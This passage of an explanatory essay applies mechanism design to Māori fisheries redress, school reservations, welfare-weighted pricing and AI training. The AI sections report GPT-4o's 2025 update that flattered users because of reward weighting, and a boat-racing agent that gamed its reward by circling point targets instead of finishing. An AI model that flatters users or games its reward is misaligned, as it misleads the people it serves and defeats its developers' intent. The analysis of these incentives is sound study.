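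The indigenous Māori had an older claim, because in the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 the Crown (the New Zealand state) had guaranteed them "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their fisheries. According to the High Court of New Zealand in *Te Ohu Kai Moana Trustee Ltd v The Attorney-General* (2025), officials setting up the quota system had made no serious effort to define Māori fishing rights. But an existing law protected those rights, and in 1987 northern tribes and the New Zealand Māori Council used it to challenge the system. A judge ordered the government to take no further steps in northern waters, and similar orders for other tribes followed. This gave Māori bargaining power, because the government could not finish the quota system without them.

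Their representatives claimed all the fisheries but offered to settle for half, which the Crown would transfer over 20 years. They got less:

- In 1989 Parliament promised them 10% of the quota in every existing fishery, in four instalments.
- In 1992 the Crown added $150 million, partly to help them buy half of Sealord, a company with 26% of all quota.
- The Crown also promised them 20% of the quota for any species it later brought into the system.

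In return, Māori permanently gave up their commercial fishing claims. The government bought the 10% back from fishers, according to the Environment Guide's *Māori Role in Commercial Fishing*, so taxpayers paid for the correction. In 2023, Canada's fisheries minister instead cut commercial quotas for baby eels by 13.7% without compensation and gave that share to First Nations. Two courts found that she had treated the licence holders unfairly, in part because she had not consulted them as promised, according to Head Topics' *Court of Appeal upholds ruling that baby eel quota transfer*.

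The 1989 law barred Māori from selling their new quota. Māori wanted the ban so that later generations would benefit. It also prevents the kind of forced sale in which B lost her land when she needed an operation. The drawback is that quota cannot move to whoever would pay most for it, though since 2001 owners have been able to sell a single year's catch and keep the quota.

The negotiators agreed on the total long before the tribes, or iwi, agreed on how to share it, and a commission held the assets for more than a decade. More than 90% of tribes accepted a formula in 2003, according to Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, and Parliament enacted it the next year. Each tribe's share of inshore quota depended on the length of its coastline, while its share of deep-water quota depended three quarters on population and one quarter on coastline. A large tribe with little coast would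 have preferred to count only population, so even tribes with the same grievance had opposing interests in the formula.

The High Court called the settlement "a conspicuous success", and Māori now control close to 30% of commercial fishing by the Environment Guide's estimate.

### A debt paid with other people's quota

Giving people property leaves the state in charge of the rules that make the property valuable. In New Zealand, Māori lost some of their settlement quota because of a provision that almost nobody understood.

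When the system began, the government had to cut some operators' catches to sustainable levels. It offered them either cash or the right to get back the tonnage they lost, for free, once catch limits rose. At that time the government sold any new quota, so honouring these rights took no quota from other owners. Then researchers discovered that the limits for orange roughy, a valuable deep-water fish, were far too high. Under the existing rules, the government would have had to pay quota owners perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to lower them. In 1990 it changed the rules so that owners held a share of whatever the limit was, with no compensation when it fell. The old rights survived, but the free quota now came from the other owners' shares.

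In the judgment's example, ten owners each hold 10% of a fishery with a limit of 100 tonnes, and one company has old rights to 60 tonnes. If the limit never changes, the shares stay the same. If it falls to 20 tonnes and then recovers, the company takes the first 60 tonnes of the increase. When the limit reaches 80 tonnes, the company owns 75% of the fishery. When it is back at 100, each of the original owners can catch 2.5 tonnes instead of 10.

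The Crown argued that Māori had accepted quota on the same terms as everyone else. It could point out that the final deed left out clauses Māori negotiators had proposed to protect their quota from harmful rule changes. Justice Boldt answered that when a lawsuit is settled for money, the agreement doesn't have to say that the payer won't take it back. He found that both sides had meant the transfer to be permanent and that neither had thought about the old rights. In March 2025 he declared that taking settlement quota without redress breached the settlement. He left the provision in force and told the two sides to negotiate the redress, so the ruling did not itself return any quota.

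The Crown has continued to transfer assets. The New Zealand Government's *Aquaculture agreement with Bay of Plenty iwi* (2026) describes a package for 12 tribal organisations that represents 5,000 hectares of new space for marine farming. Arguments over the rules also continue. The *Fishing and Fishing Impacts Work Programme Information Pack* (August 2026), a briefing for tribal fishing bodies, includes a response to proposed bans on bottom trawling. A ban could reduce the value of settlement quota without taking any of it away, but it could also be good environmental policy.

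### Reserved seats and the order of filling

Governments can reserve school places for members of a group that was unjustly denied them in the past, though they cannot give back a place that someone should have had 40 years ago. How much this helps depends on whether the school fills the reserved or the open places first.

Suppose a school has ten seats and reserves five for members of a group. Members hold the odd-numbered ranks among the applicants, and other applicants hold the even-numbered ranks.

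| Rule | Ranks admitted | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | 1 to 10 | 5 |
| Five reserved seats, filled first | 1 to 10 | 5 |
| Five reserved seats, filled last | 1 to 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 8 |
| Eight reserved seats, filled first | 1 to 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 8 |

If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to the members ranked 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, who would have got in anyway. The open seats then go to the outsiders ranked 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, ahead of the next member, who is ranked 11th. If the school fills the open seats first, three members win open seats, and the reserved seats go to the next five members.

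Five reserved seats filled last can admit the same people as eight filled first. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) proved in *Reserve Design* that filling a school's reserved seats later, or reserving more seats, never reduces the number of students assigned there from the group the seats are reserved for.

Boston gave children living within walking distance priority for half of each school's seats, a compromise between families who wanted schools near home and those who wanted more choice. But the city filled the walk-zone seats first. Neighbours with good lottery numbers took those seats, and the remaining neighbours had to compete for the open half with worse numbers, so most of the intended preference disappeared. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (2013), which was later revised, found that reversing the order, while still reserving half the seats, would have raised the number of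 local children admitted by almost three quarters of the difference between no neighbourhood priority and full priority. For a school that would have had 40 local children with no priority and 80 with full priority, a change of that size would be almost 30 children.

Boston's walk-zone priority favoured people who could afford to live near good schools, and was not a remedy for past injustice. An error in the order of filling seats weakened this priority, and may therefore have helped some children whose families the old segregation had kept out of those neighbourhoods. When researchers explained the effect, the city abandoned the priority instead of correcting the order.

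Reserved seats also place the burden of an old wrong on a few individuals. In the example, the outsiders ranked 6, 8 and 10, who segregated no one, lose their places to members ranked 11, 13 and 15. The members who benefit were already close to admission and may be the ones the injustice harmed least. However, an outsider's higher rank may come from the better schools and housing that segregation gave their family. This is a good reason not to treat the ranking as neutral, but it does not determine how many places a school should reserve.

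### How India's courts chose an order

India has reserved government jobs and university places since the 1950s. In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), its Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of reservation. **Vertical reservations** are for Scheduled Castes (groups that others once treated as untouchable), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. **Horizontal reservations**, for groups such as women and disabled people, cut across the vertical categories.

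Under a vertical reservation, a member of a Scheduled Caste who scores well enough for an open seat takes it without using up a reserved one. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (2023) explains this rule, which economists call "over-and-above" and which has the same effect as filling the open seats first. A horizontal reservation only guarantees a minimum, so a woman who gets in on her score counts towards the women's quota, as if the reserved seats were filled first. In the ten-seat school, a vertical reservation of five would admit eight members and a horizontal one would admit five.

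The two kinds of reservation were hard to combine. In *Anil Kumar Gupta* (1995), the Supreme Court decided that horizontal reservations apply separately within each vertical category, including the open one, as *Designing Direct Matching Mechanism for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* (2020) recounts. That left a question about the women's places in the open category. Suppose there are three open posts, one of them guaranteed to a woman, and a fourth post for Backward Classes. The candidates are:

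| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Three men from no reserved category | 90, 88, 86 |
| Backward Class man | 85 |
| Backward Class woman | 84 |
| Woman from no reserved category | 80 |

Some authorities let only women who belonged to no reserved category claim the guaranteed place. The woman with 80 then got an open post, the Backward Class man got the fourth post, and the woman with 84 got nothing. She would have done better to hide her caste, so the procedure put honest applicants at a disadvantage and ignored merit.

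Tayfun Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez analysed this problem in a 2022 article. The Supreme Court had rejected the practice in *Saurav Yadav* (2020), and candidates from every category may now compete for the women's places among the open posts, so the woman with 84 in the example gets the job. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021), an earlier version of the article, shows that the Court's revised fairness requirements leave only one lawful procedure when nobody belongs to two horizontal groups, although the Court had not set out to choose an algorithm. An authority first fills the guaranteed places in the open category with the best eligible candidates, whatever their caste, then fills the other open places by score, and then does the same within each reserved category.

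### Giving some people's dollars more weight

A **welfare weight** is the value a designer puts on giving a particular person one more dollar. On the private road, the designer could count Tom's and Vera's values double because it knew who they were. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, study a designer who cannot see who needs money most. Asking people doesn't help if everyone gains by claiming to be poor. But people who offer little for a necessity are more likely to be poor, so the designer can use their offers as some evidence of need.

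Suppose a city has 80 heaters for 100 households, which would pay amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100 for one. The 25 households that would pay less than $25 are poor, and the city gives each of them a weight of 3. It gives each of the other 75 a weight of 1/3, so the average weight is 1. The city divides any revenue equally among all 100 households.

If the city charges $20, it sells all 80 heaters to the households that would pay the most. It could instead let each household either buy a guaranteed heater for $20 or enter a free lottery with a 50% chance of winning one. The 60 households that would pay more than $40 buy a heater, and the other 40 enter the lottery for the remaining 20.

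| Average gain per household, including its share of revenue | $20 price | $20 price or free lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 25 poor households | $16.50 | $18.25 |
| 75 other households | $58.50 | $55.25 |
| All households | $48.00 | $46.00 |
| All households, weighted | $27.00 | $27.50 |

The lottery costs $2 per household because some heaters go to people who hardly want them. The city still prefers it because the poor gain and the city gives their dollars more weight. If the weights were 2 for the poor and 2/3 for everyone else, the city would prefer the plain price.

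Dworczak gives the general condition for a single price to be best in a market like this one, where values are evenly spread and revenue returns to everyone equally. People at every level of willingness to pay must have an expected weight of at most twice the average. Otherwise, rationing is best for some costs of supplying the good.

The 2 comes from the virtual value, 2v - 1, where v is a buyer's value in units of $100. A designer who also cares about the buyers adds the discounts that go to everyone with a higher value, multiplied by their weights. The benefit of serving a buyer with value v is then

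total weight of the buyers above v + 2v - 1.

As v increases, the last part rises at a rate of 2, while the total weight falls at a rate equal to the weight at v. If that weight is above 2, the designer prefers to serve someone with a slightly lower value. The designer cannot give lower bidders better odds, because higher bidders would pose as them. The closest it can get is a lottery that gives both the same odds.

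Similar reasoning applies to sellers. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago explains that people who are desperate for cash accept low prices, which keeps the market price low. With a minimum price, those who managed to sell would earn more, but others would find no buyer.

Many economists would reply that a city should give poor people cash and let the market allocate heaters. Dworczak answers that this assumes the government can tell who is poor. That is a good answer where the government has little information, but a weaker one where tax records already identify the poor. The lottery also relies on a low offer for a heater as a rough sign of poverty, but a rich household with good insulation may offer little, and a poor family with a sick child may offer a lot.

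### Who counts as a member

Compensating a group requires someone to decide who belongs to it and who speaks for it. When the fisheries commission divided the settlement, urban Māori organisations claimed a share for people who had lost touch with their tribes. In 2001 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, ruled that the assets were for the traditional tribes. Urban Māori could still benefit as members of a tribe, but they had no separate share.

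The choice of a starting date can decide which group receives redress. In 1835 Ngāti Mutunga, a Māori tribe, invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved many of the Moriori who lived there. The Crown later took over the islands, and both peoples have claims against it. A Moriori negotiator says that in 1870 the Crown gave nearly all the land to Ngāti Mutunga by applying the mainland custom of title by conquest. RNZ's *Moriori accuses Crown of not being neutral on issues with Ngāti Mutunga* (2026) reports on a Court of Appeal hearing over a draft settlement that recognises Ngāti Mutunga's authority in the islands. Ngāti Mutunga's chair replies that their grievance is with the Crown and that they support redress for Moriori. The dispute concerns a general settlement, not fishing quota, but it shows why a designer cannot simply restore the original owners, since restoring the position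 of 1840 would confirm a conquest made five years earlier.

Reserved seats also raise the problem of how to count people who belong to several groups. Suppose an Indian university guarantees one place to a woman and one to a disabled person. If a disabled woman gets in, she could count towards both guarantees or only one. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) considers the rule that counts her for both, and notes that counting her only once may achieve more affirmative action, though it may select somewhat less on merit. The law remains ambiguous about which rule applies.

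A designer who uses welfare weights to favor poorer people does not need a list of who belongs to the wronged group. But a rich descendant of someone whose land was taken gets no extra weight, while a poor grandson of the man who took it does. This fits Waldron's view but not Nozick's, because the weights do not depend on who took what from whom.

### Legal limits and proxies

Laws often restrict how designers may use group membership. In *Indra Sawhney*, India's Supreme Court said that reservations should normally cover no more than half the places. In *Parents Involved v. Seattle School District* (2007), the United States Supreme Court struck down two school plans that used individual pupils' race to decide some assignments. New Zealand's transfers to Māori had a firmer legal basis because Māori claimed specific rights under a treaty and did not need a general exception for disadvantaged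 groups.

Designers who cannot use race sometimes use a proxy, such as neighbourhood or family income. Chicago's selective high schools, for instance, divide applicants into four tiers based on features of their neighbourhoods. Suppose a city once segregated a group that now has 200 children. The city reserves school places for a neighbourhood where 150 of them live, along with 100 other children. The reserve misses a quarter of the group, and 40% of the children it covers are not in the group. Families can also move to the neighbourhood to get a reserved place, which is easier for richer families.

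Targeting by income can give the whole benefit to people outside the group that was wronged. India now reserves places for "economically weaker sections", a category that excludes people who already qualify through the caste reservations. This policy may help poor people, but it does not correct for caste. Welfare weights based on willingness to pay have the same limitation, although they are unlikely to break a law against racial criteria because they do not mention race.

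### Choices in the technical details

An official who dislikes a reservation can agree to a generous percentage and then weaken it by filling the reserved seats first. In the ten-seat school, the group gets five places or eight depending on the order, and the announcement that half the seats are reserved is true either way. There is no evidence that Boston's officials did this on purpose, but neither side in the public argument about the 50% figure could see how much difference it made. Publishing the results under both orders would have quickly exposed the problem.

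The Crown benefited from the fishing provision because other owners' quota paid off its debt. Boldt found that neither the Crown nor Parliament had acted deliberately, and some officials may not have understood the change. But ignorance cannot explain the later delay, because in 2019 a working group of officials, Māori and industry representatives recommended paying the companies to give up their old rights. The minister declined to pursue the recommendation, saying he would rather let the courts decide. The Crown also defended the provision as one that applied equally to every owner. A designer with its own interests can therefore benefit from an unplanned mistake, as long as it controls whether anyone corrects it.

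Such a designer can use welfare weights to justify high prices. Suppose the city can now buy any number of heaters for $20 each and keeps the weights of 3 and 1/3. By Dworczak's formula, it should charge $52, because the households that buy at that price have a weight of only 1/3, and a dollar does more good if it is taken from them and shared among everyone. A monopolist who cares only about profit would charge $60. A household could hardly tell from the price alone whether it was buying from such a monopolist or from a city following the formula, so it would have to check whether it received its $15.36 share of the profit.

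## Training AI on human feedback as a mechanism with an interested designer

People whose opinions shape a chatbot seldom have anything as definite to check as the city's households, who could check whether their share of the money arrived. Developers gather many of those opinions through **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a **reward model**, a second AI model that scores any response. The developer then has the chatbot write responses and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

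To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume that a person picks response A over response B with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, people should pick A 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, 88%. The developer sees the percentages and works back to the scores.

In mechanism design terms, the raters who compare a chatbot's responses are agents, and a rater's type is how much they value each possible response. The developer is the designer, and the chatbot's behaviour is the outcome. The mechanism consists of the questions raters get, the answers they can give and the procedure that turns those answers into behaviour. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are agents too, even if they don't know that the developer trains on their clicks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that raters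 may be inattentive or pursue a political aim, and that the developer's contracts determine who the raters are.

### How a rater can gain by lying

Suppose three raters decide how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 (it answers everything) to 10 (it refuses anything risky). They want settings of 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the developer averages honest reports, the setting is 5. The first rater can lower it to 4.3 by reporting 0 instead of 2, and the others can also gain by misreporting. If all three exaggerate as far as it helps them, they report 0, 2 and 10, the average is 4, and nobody can bring it closer to what they want by changing their own report. Every report is now false, and a developer who believed them would think the raters disagreed more than they do.

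If the developer takes the median of the honest reports, the setting is also 4, and nobody gains by lying. The first rater can change the median only by reporting more than 4, which raises it, and the third only by reporting less than 4, which lowers it. Either change moves the setting further from what that rater wants, and the second rater already has what she wants. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out the conditions under which rules of this kind are strategy-proof. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that people may hold any ranking of the options, and none of these raters prefers both extremes to the middle.

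The median ignores how far away the other raters are. The third rater could want 5 or 10 and the result would still be 4. Whether this is a loss depends on how we measure welfare. The three raters' distances from the setting add up to 7 under the median and 8 under the average, so the median does better by total distance. But if a miss twice as large is four times as bad, the average does better.

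Real raters compare responses instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate. A rater who likes A one point better than B would honestly choose A in about 73 of 100 similar comparisons. If she chooses it 95 times, the reward model will estimate the gap at almost three points.

Raters can also lie about how they rank responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF can work like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point for every response a rater puts below it. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B pretend to like A least, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

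*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make an existing method for combining conflicting preferences perform almost as badly as possible by claiming to care about something that matters to nobody. Suppose nine raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the tenth has the opposite tastes. B also rhymes, which none of them cares about. If the tenth rater claims that rhyme is worth 9 to him, B's reported total is 10 against 9 for A, so the chatbot learns to give B, and real total welfare falls from 9 to 1. Under VCG he would owe 9 for a gain of 1, so he would have no reason to lie, but raters don't normally pay for their influence.

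*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to how often raters choose each response. If raters always choose the response they like better, however slight their preference, they can lie only about which response they prefer. In this limit, RLHF becomes strategy-proof and amounts to a separate vote on each issue. Ordinary RLHF approaches this limit exponentially as raters become more decisive. But in the limit, the developer learns nothing about how strongly anyone feels, the same defect that led a majority vote to reject the road Ruth badly wanted.

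### What strategy-proofness costs

In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues proposed that developers use social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to combine feedback from people who disagree. Luise Ge and colleagues tested training methods against standards like those theorists apply to voting rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues pointed out that both groups assumed honest feedback, and asked what developers would have to give up to guarantee it.

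They find that with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however many comparisons it collects. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. The compromise produces a total of 9.9, while a method that follows one rater, even one chosen at random, produces 1.

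The proof treats training as an election in which the chatbot's possible behaviours are the candidates, so a strategy-proof training method would give a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either follows one voter or only ever picks from the same two candidates, which may be worthless to everybody. A developer whose raters mostly agree would lose much less.

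To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the features of the chatbot's behaviour, and that the developer can set each feature independently. Their method estimates every rater's weights and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. With perfect estimates, this would be equivalent to a majority vote on each feature, and no rater could gain by voting against their own taste.

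With imperfect estimates, a rater can still gain a little by lying. The limit on that gain halves when the rater makes four times as many comparisons. The limit also depends on whether those comparisons cover every way the chatbot might learn to behave, including bad ones, because a liar could push the chatbot towards behaviour the comparisons never tested. One part of the guarantee weakens as more raters join, and to keep it unchanged with twice as many raters, each would have to make about four times as many comparisons.

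The second assumption is hard to satisfy. A chatbot cannot give more detail in fewer words, so a developer who sets one partly sets the other. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method with a weaker property. The method aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. A group can gain by misreporting, but only up to a limit, and it does best to report its first choice honestly.

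Developers could also pay raters to answer honestly. Some researchers have adapted VCG payments to RLHF, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Peer prediction schemes instead set a rater's pay by comparing their answers with other people's, which works even when no answer is objectively right. In the simplest version, two raters earn a bonus when they agree. A rater with unusual tastes then earns more by guessing what most people would say, so the developer may learn less about minority tastes.

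Kleine Buening and colleagues raise political manipulation by raters as a possibility but report no case of it. A contractor who compares a few hundred responses has little influence on a chatbot and perhaps little interest in how it behaves, while an organised group has more of both. Even honest feedback can lead to bad results, depending on how the developer uses it.

### The update that flattered its users

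Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer wants to maximise the raters' average welfare. A company also wants people to use its product. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. According to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

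OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores responses with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the chatbot's behaviour. An April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

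A small change in the weights can determine which response scores higher overall. For example, an honest response might score 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on clicks | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The users in this example reported exactly what they liked, and training did what the developer set it up to do. The mistake is treating a click as a measure of what is good for the person who clicked. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks training on thumbs-up data at all is risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

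*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that raters can prefer responses that agree with the user almost every time, while the reward model scores those responses lower on average than ones that disagree. Suppose every response that disagrees scores 0, while 95% of those that agree score 3 and the other 5% are so bad that they score -100. Raters would choose the response that agrees about 90% of the time, yet such responses average -2.15. A developer therefore has to examine the scores as well as raters' usual preferences.

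Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's pre-launch tests didn't include one for sycophancy, the results of the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with those users and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to let behavioural problems block future launches even when the metrics look good.

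Users who enjoy flattery give good ratings and may come back more often, so a harmful change can look like a commercial success. The episode is better evidence that companies tend to miss such harms than that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot, since the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's account is the main source on the causes, and it does not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

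People noticed the flattery in April 2025 because it was extreme. Users would find a smaller shift hard to detect. Someone whose business plan gets warm praise cannot tell whether the plan is good or the developer has raised the weight on users' approval. In Akbarpour and Li's terms, a small increase in that weight could be a safe deviation for a developer that had promised to put honesty first, because each user would see only responses that an honest chatbot might have given.

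### Advertisements under the answers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort" (Tangermann, *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*). In January 2026 the company announced that it would try advertising there. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Tests began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Labelled advertisements appeared below the answers. OpenAI said it would not show them to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

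Zoë Hitzig, the economist who coined the term "normative gap", resigned from OpenAI after two years there, on the day the advertising tests began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*. She does not object to advertising in itself, and accepts that AI is expensive and that advertisements can keep it available to people who can't pay. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

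This is an argument about commitment. Hitzig cites the precedent of Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. Users have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Like Ada in the second-price auction, they gave honest reports to a designer who might later profit from those reports.

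OpenAI says it chooses advertisements using models and code separate from those that generate ChatGPT's answers, and that an auction sets their placement and price, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If this works as described, an advertiser cannot pay for a favourable answer. But OpenAI still has an interest in answers that keep people talking.

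Suppose one answer is worth 10 to a user, who reads it and leaves after seeing two advertisements. Another is worth 9, but it prompts more questions, and the user sees five. If OpenAI values each advertisement it shows at 0.5, and otherwise cares only about the answer's value to the user, it gets 11 from the first answer and 11.5 from the second. It would prefer to train the chatbot to give the second, even though no advertiser influenced its content.

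The promise not to optimise for time spent would rule out the most direct way to do this. Hitzig cites reports that OpenAI already optimises for the number of people who use ChatGPT each day. A company could do that and still keep the promise as worded.

The evidence so far mainly shows how fast the advertising business has grown. *OpenAI lays out ad-credit policies* (Sheena, 2026) cites estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, that American users saw 105% more advertisements per hour in late July than in April, and that the number of advertisers rose from 298 to 820. EconoTimes reports that advertising had reached 89 countries by October and was earning $1 billion a year in revenue at the rate recorded at the end of August. Digiday reports that the company's target is $2.5 billion.

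The rules have also changed, four times between March and August by the count in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). The change in that headline need not break the original promise, because an advertisement for a health product is different from an advertisement beside a question about health. In February OpenAI said it would show the most relevant advertisement first, before the auction EconoTimes describes. In October it introduced a visual format, which *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates with advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

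There is little evidence on whether advertising harms ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reported in March, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, but it did not publish the measures. Trust is also a poor test of whether answers have changed, since users at first liked April's flattering update. An outsider could ask ChatGPT the same questions on plans with and without ads and compare the answers. This might reveal whether ads directly influence answers, but if both plans use the same model, it would miss any change OpenAI had made in training.

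OpenAI could point out that users can pay for a plan without advertisements, or turn advertisements off on the free plan and accept fewer messages. So the participation constraint holds, as it did for Uber's drivers, but OpenAI also sets the terms of the alternatives.

Hitzig proposes three ways to change the incentives. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge to fund free access, which would make the company less dependent on advertisers. A board that included users' representatives could have binding authority over how the company uses conversations, though someone would have to keep the board independent. An independent trust or cooperative could control users' data, with a legal duty to act in their interests. Members of the Swiss cooperative MIDATA, for example, store their health data on its platform and decide case by case whether to share it with researchers.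 This last proposal goes furthest because it changes the starting entitlements, so the company would need permission to use data it now controls.

### Who gets a say

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters represent the population the chatbot will serve. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022, and acknowledged that they did not represent everyone its models would affect. The theory treats reports as evidence of what agents value, but such raters follow the developer's written instructions, so their choices partly reflect what the developer wants. Contractors can object to the instructions, but they may not get more work if they ignore them.

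Users' clicks come from a much larger group, but users choose whether to click. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users prefer candour and 100 prefer flattery. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second click on a response that suits them, the developer receives 9 clicks for candour and 20 for flattery. A strategy-proof rule would not help, because the clicks are already honest and the rule can only combine the reports it receives.

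Some of the people a chatbot affects never use it. For example, a landlord may ask a chatbot how to refuse a tenant, and only the landlord rates the answer.

### Who owned the training data

Before a chatbot learns from feedback, it learns from a huge amount of text, most of it written by people other than its developers. Those writers' rights in the text are starting entitlements, and developers dispute how far they extend. Fortune (2024) reports that Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in 2024, after nearly four years as a researcher, partly because he had concluded that its training broke copyright law.

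The largest settlement of such a claim in 2025 involved Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books. That June, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training on books was fair use and so needed no permission, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

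Under this ruling, an author could object to the theft of a copy but not to the training. If Anthropic had bought a second-hand copy of each book for $10 and scanned it, it would have owed the authors nothing. The settlement covered only books with a registered copyright, so some authors whose books Anthropic had pirated got no share. The settlement compensates for past piracy and leaves the rules for future training almost unchanged.

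If every author had a veto, an author who bargained alone would still get very little, because a developer can leave out one book and lose almost nothing, even if all the books together are worth billions to it. Authors would do better bargaining as a group, but the group could then block a useful system by refusing, and someone would have to decide who spoke for the authors.

Māori have made a collective claim of this kind over their language. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers to record themselves and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and declined to sell them to outside companies. Its licence requires users of the data to have permission and to benefit Māori. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system, in 2022, it disclosed that the training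 data included almost 1,400 hours of Māori audio. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had shown who gave permission to use that audio.

Their argument starts with the history of the Māori language. Schools once punished Māori children for speaking it, and Māori families and broadcasters did much of the work of reviving it. Te Hiku's staff compare taking the recordings with taking land, and fear that foreign companies will sell the language back to its speakers. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found that the language was a treasure under the Treaty of Waitangi. But the treaty binds the Crown, and OpenAI is not a party to it.

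A developer could answer that Whisper helps Māori speakers too, and that a system without Māori audio would serve them worse. Individual speakers may also have been happy to put their recordings online. Te Hiku claims that such permission is for the community to give. That raises the question of who counts as the community, which urban Māori also raised about the fisheries. Some speakers might also accept an offer that others would refuse.

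A right to refuse the use of recordings is worth much less once a model has been trained on them, because the developer cannot easily remove what the model learned without training it again on other data. The Crown, by contrast, could settle the fisheries claim by buying quota and handing it over. People can still be paid after training, as the authors were.

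## AI systems as participants and as designers

A mechanism designer takes as given how much a bidder values a painting and looks for rules that will lead the bidder to report it honestly. When the bidder is an AI agent, its developer has partly created its preferences through training. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people who send AI agents to bargain for them could choose preferences that make the agents harder to bargain with.

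Suppose Ada's painting is worth $40 to her and $60 to Ben. If Ada's AI agent refuses anything below $58, Ben does best to pay $58. If Ben's AI agent refuses to pay more than $42, Ada does best to accept $42. But if Ada and Ben both set these limits, their agents cannot agree, and together they lose a gain of $20.

AI agents might also make promises that people cannot. If two AI agents can read each other's programs, each can cooperate only if the other's program does the same. An AI seller whose program bidders can read could prove that it will charge the second-highest bid. But today's AI agents run on neural networks, and even their developers cannot reliably predict an agent's behavior by inspecting its network.

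### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Developers often train AI agents with a **reward function**, which scores their actions much as a reward model scores a chatbot's responses. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race.

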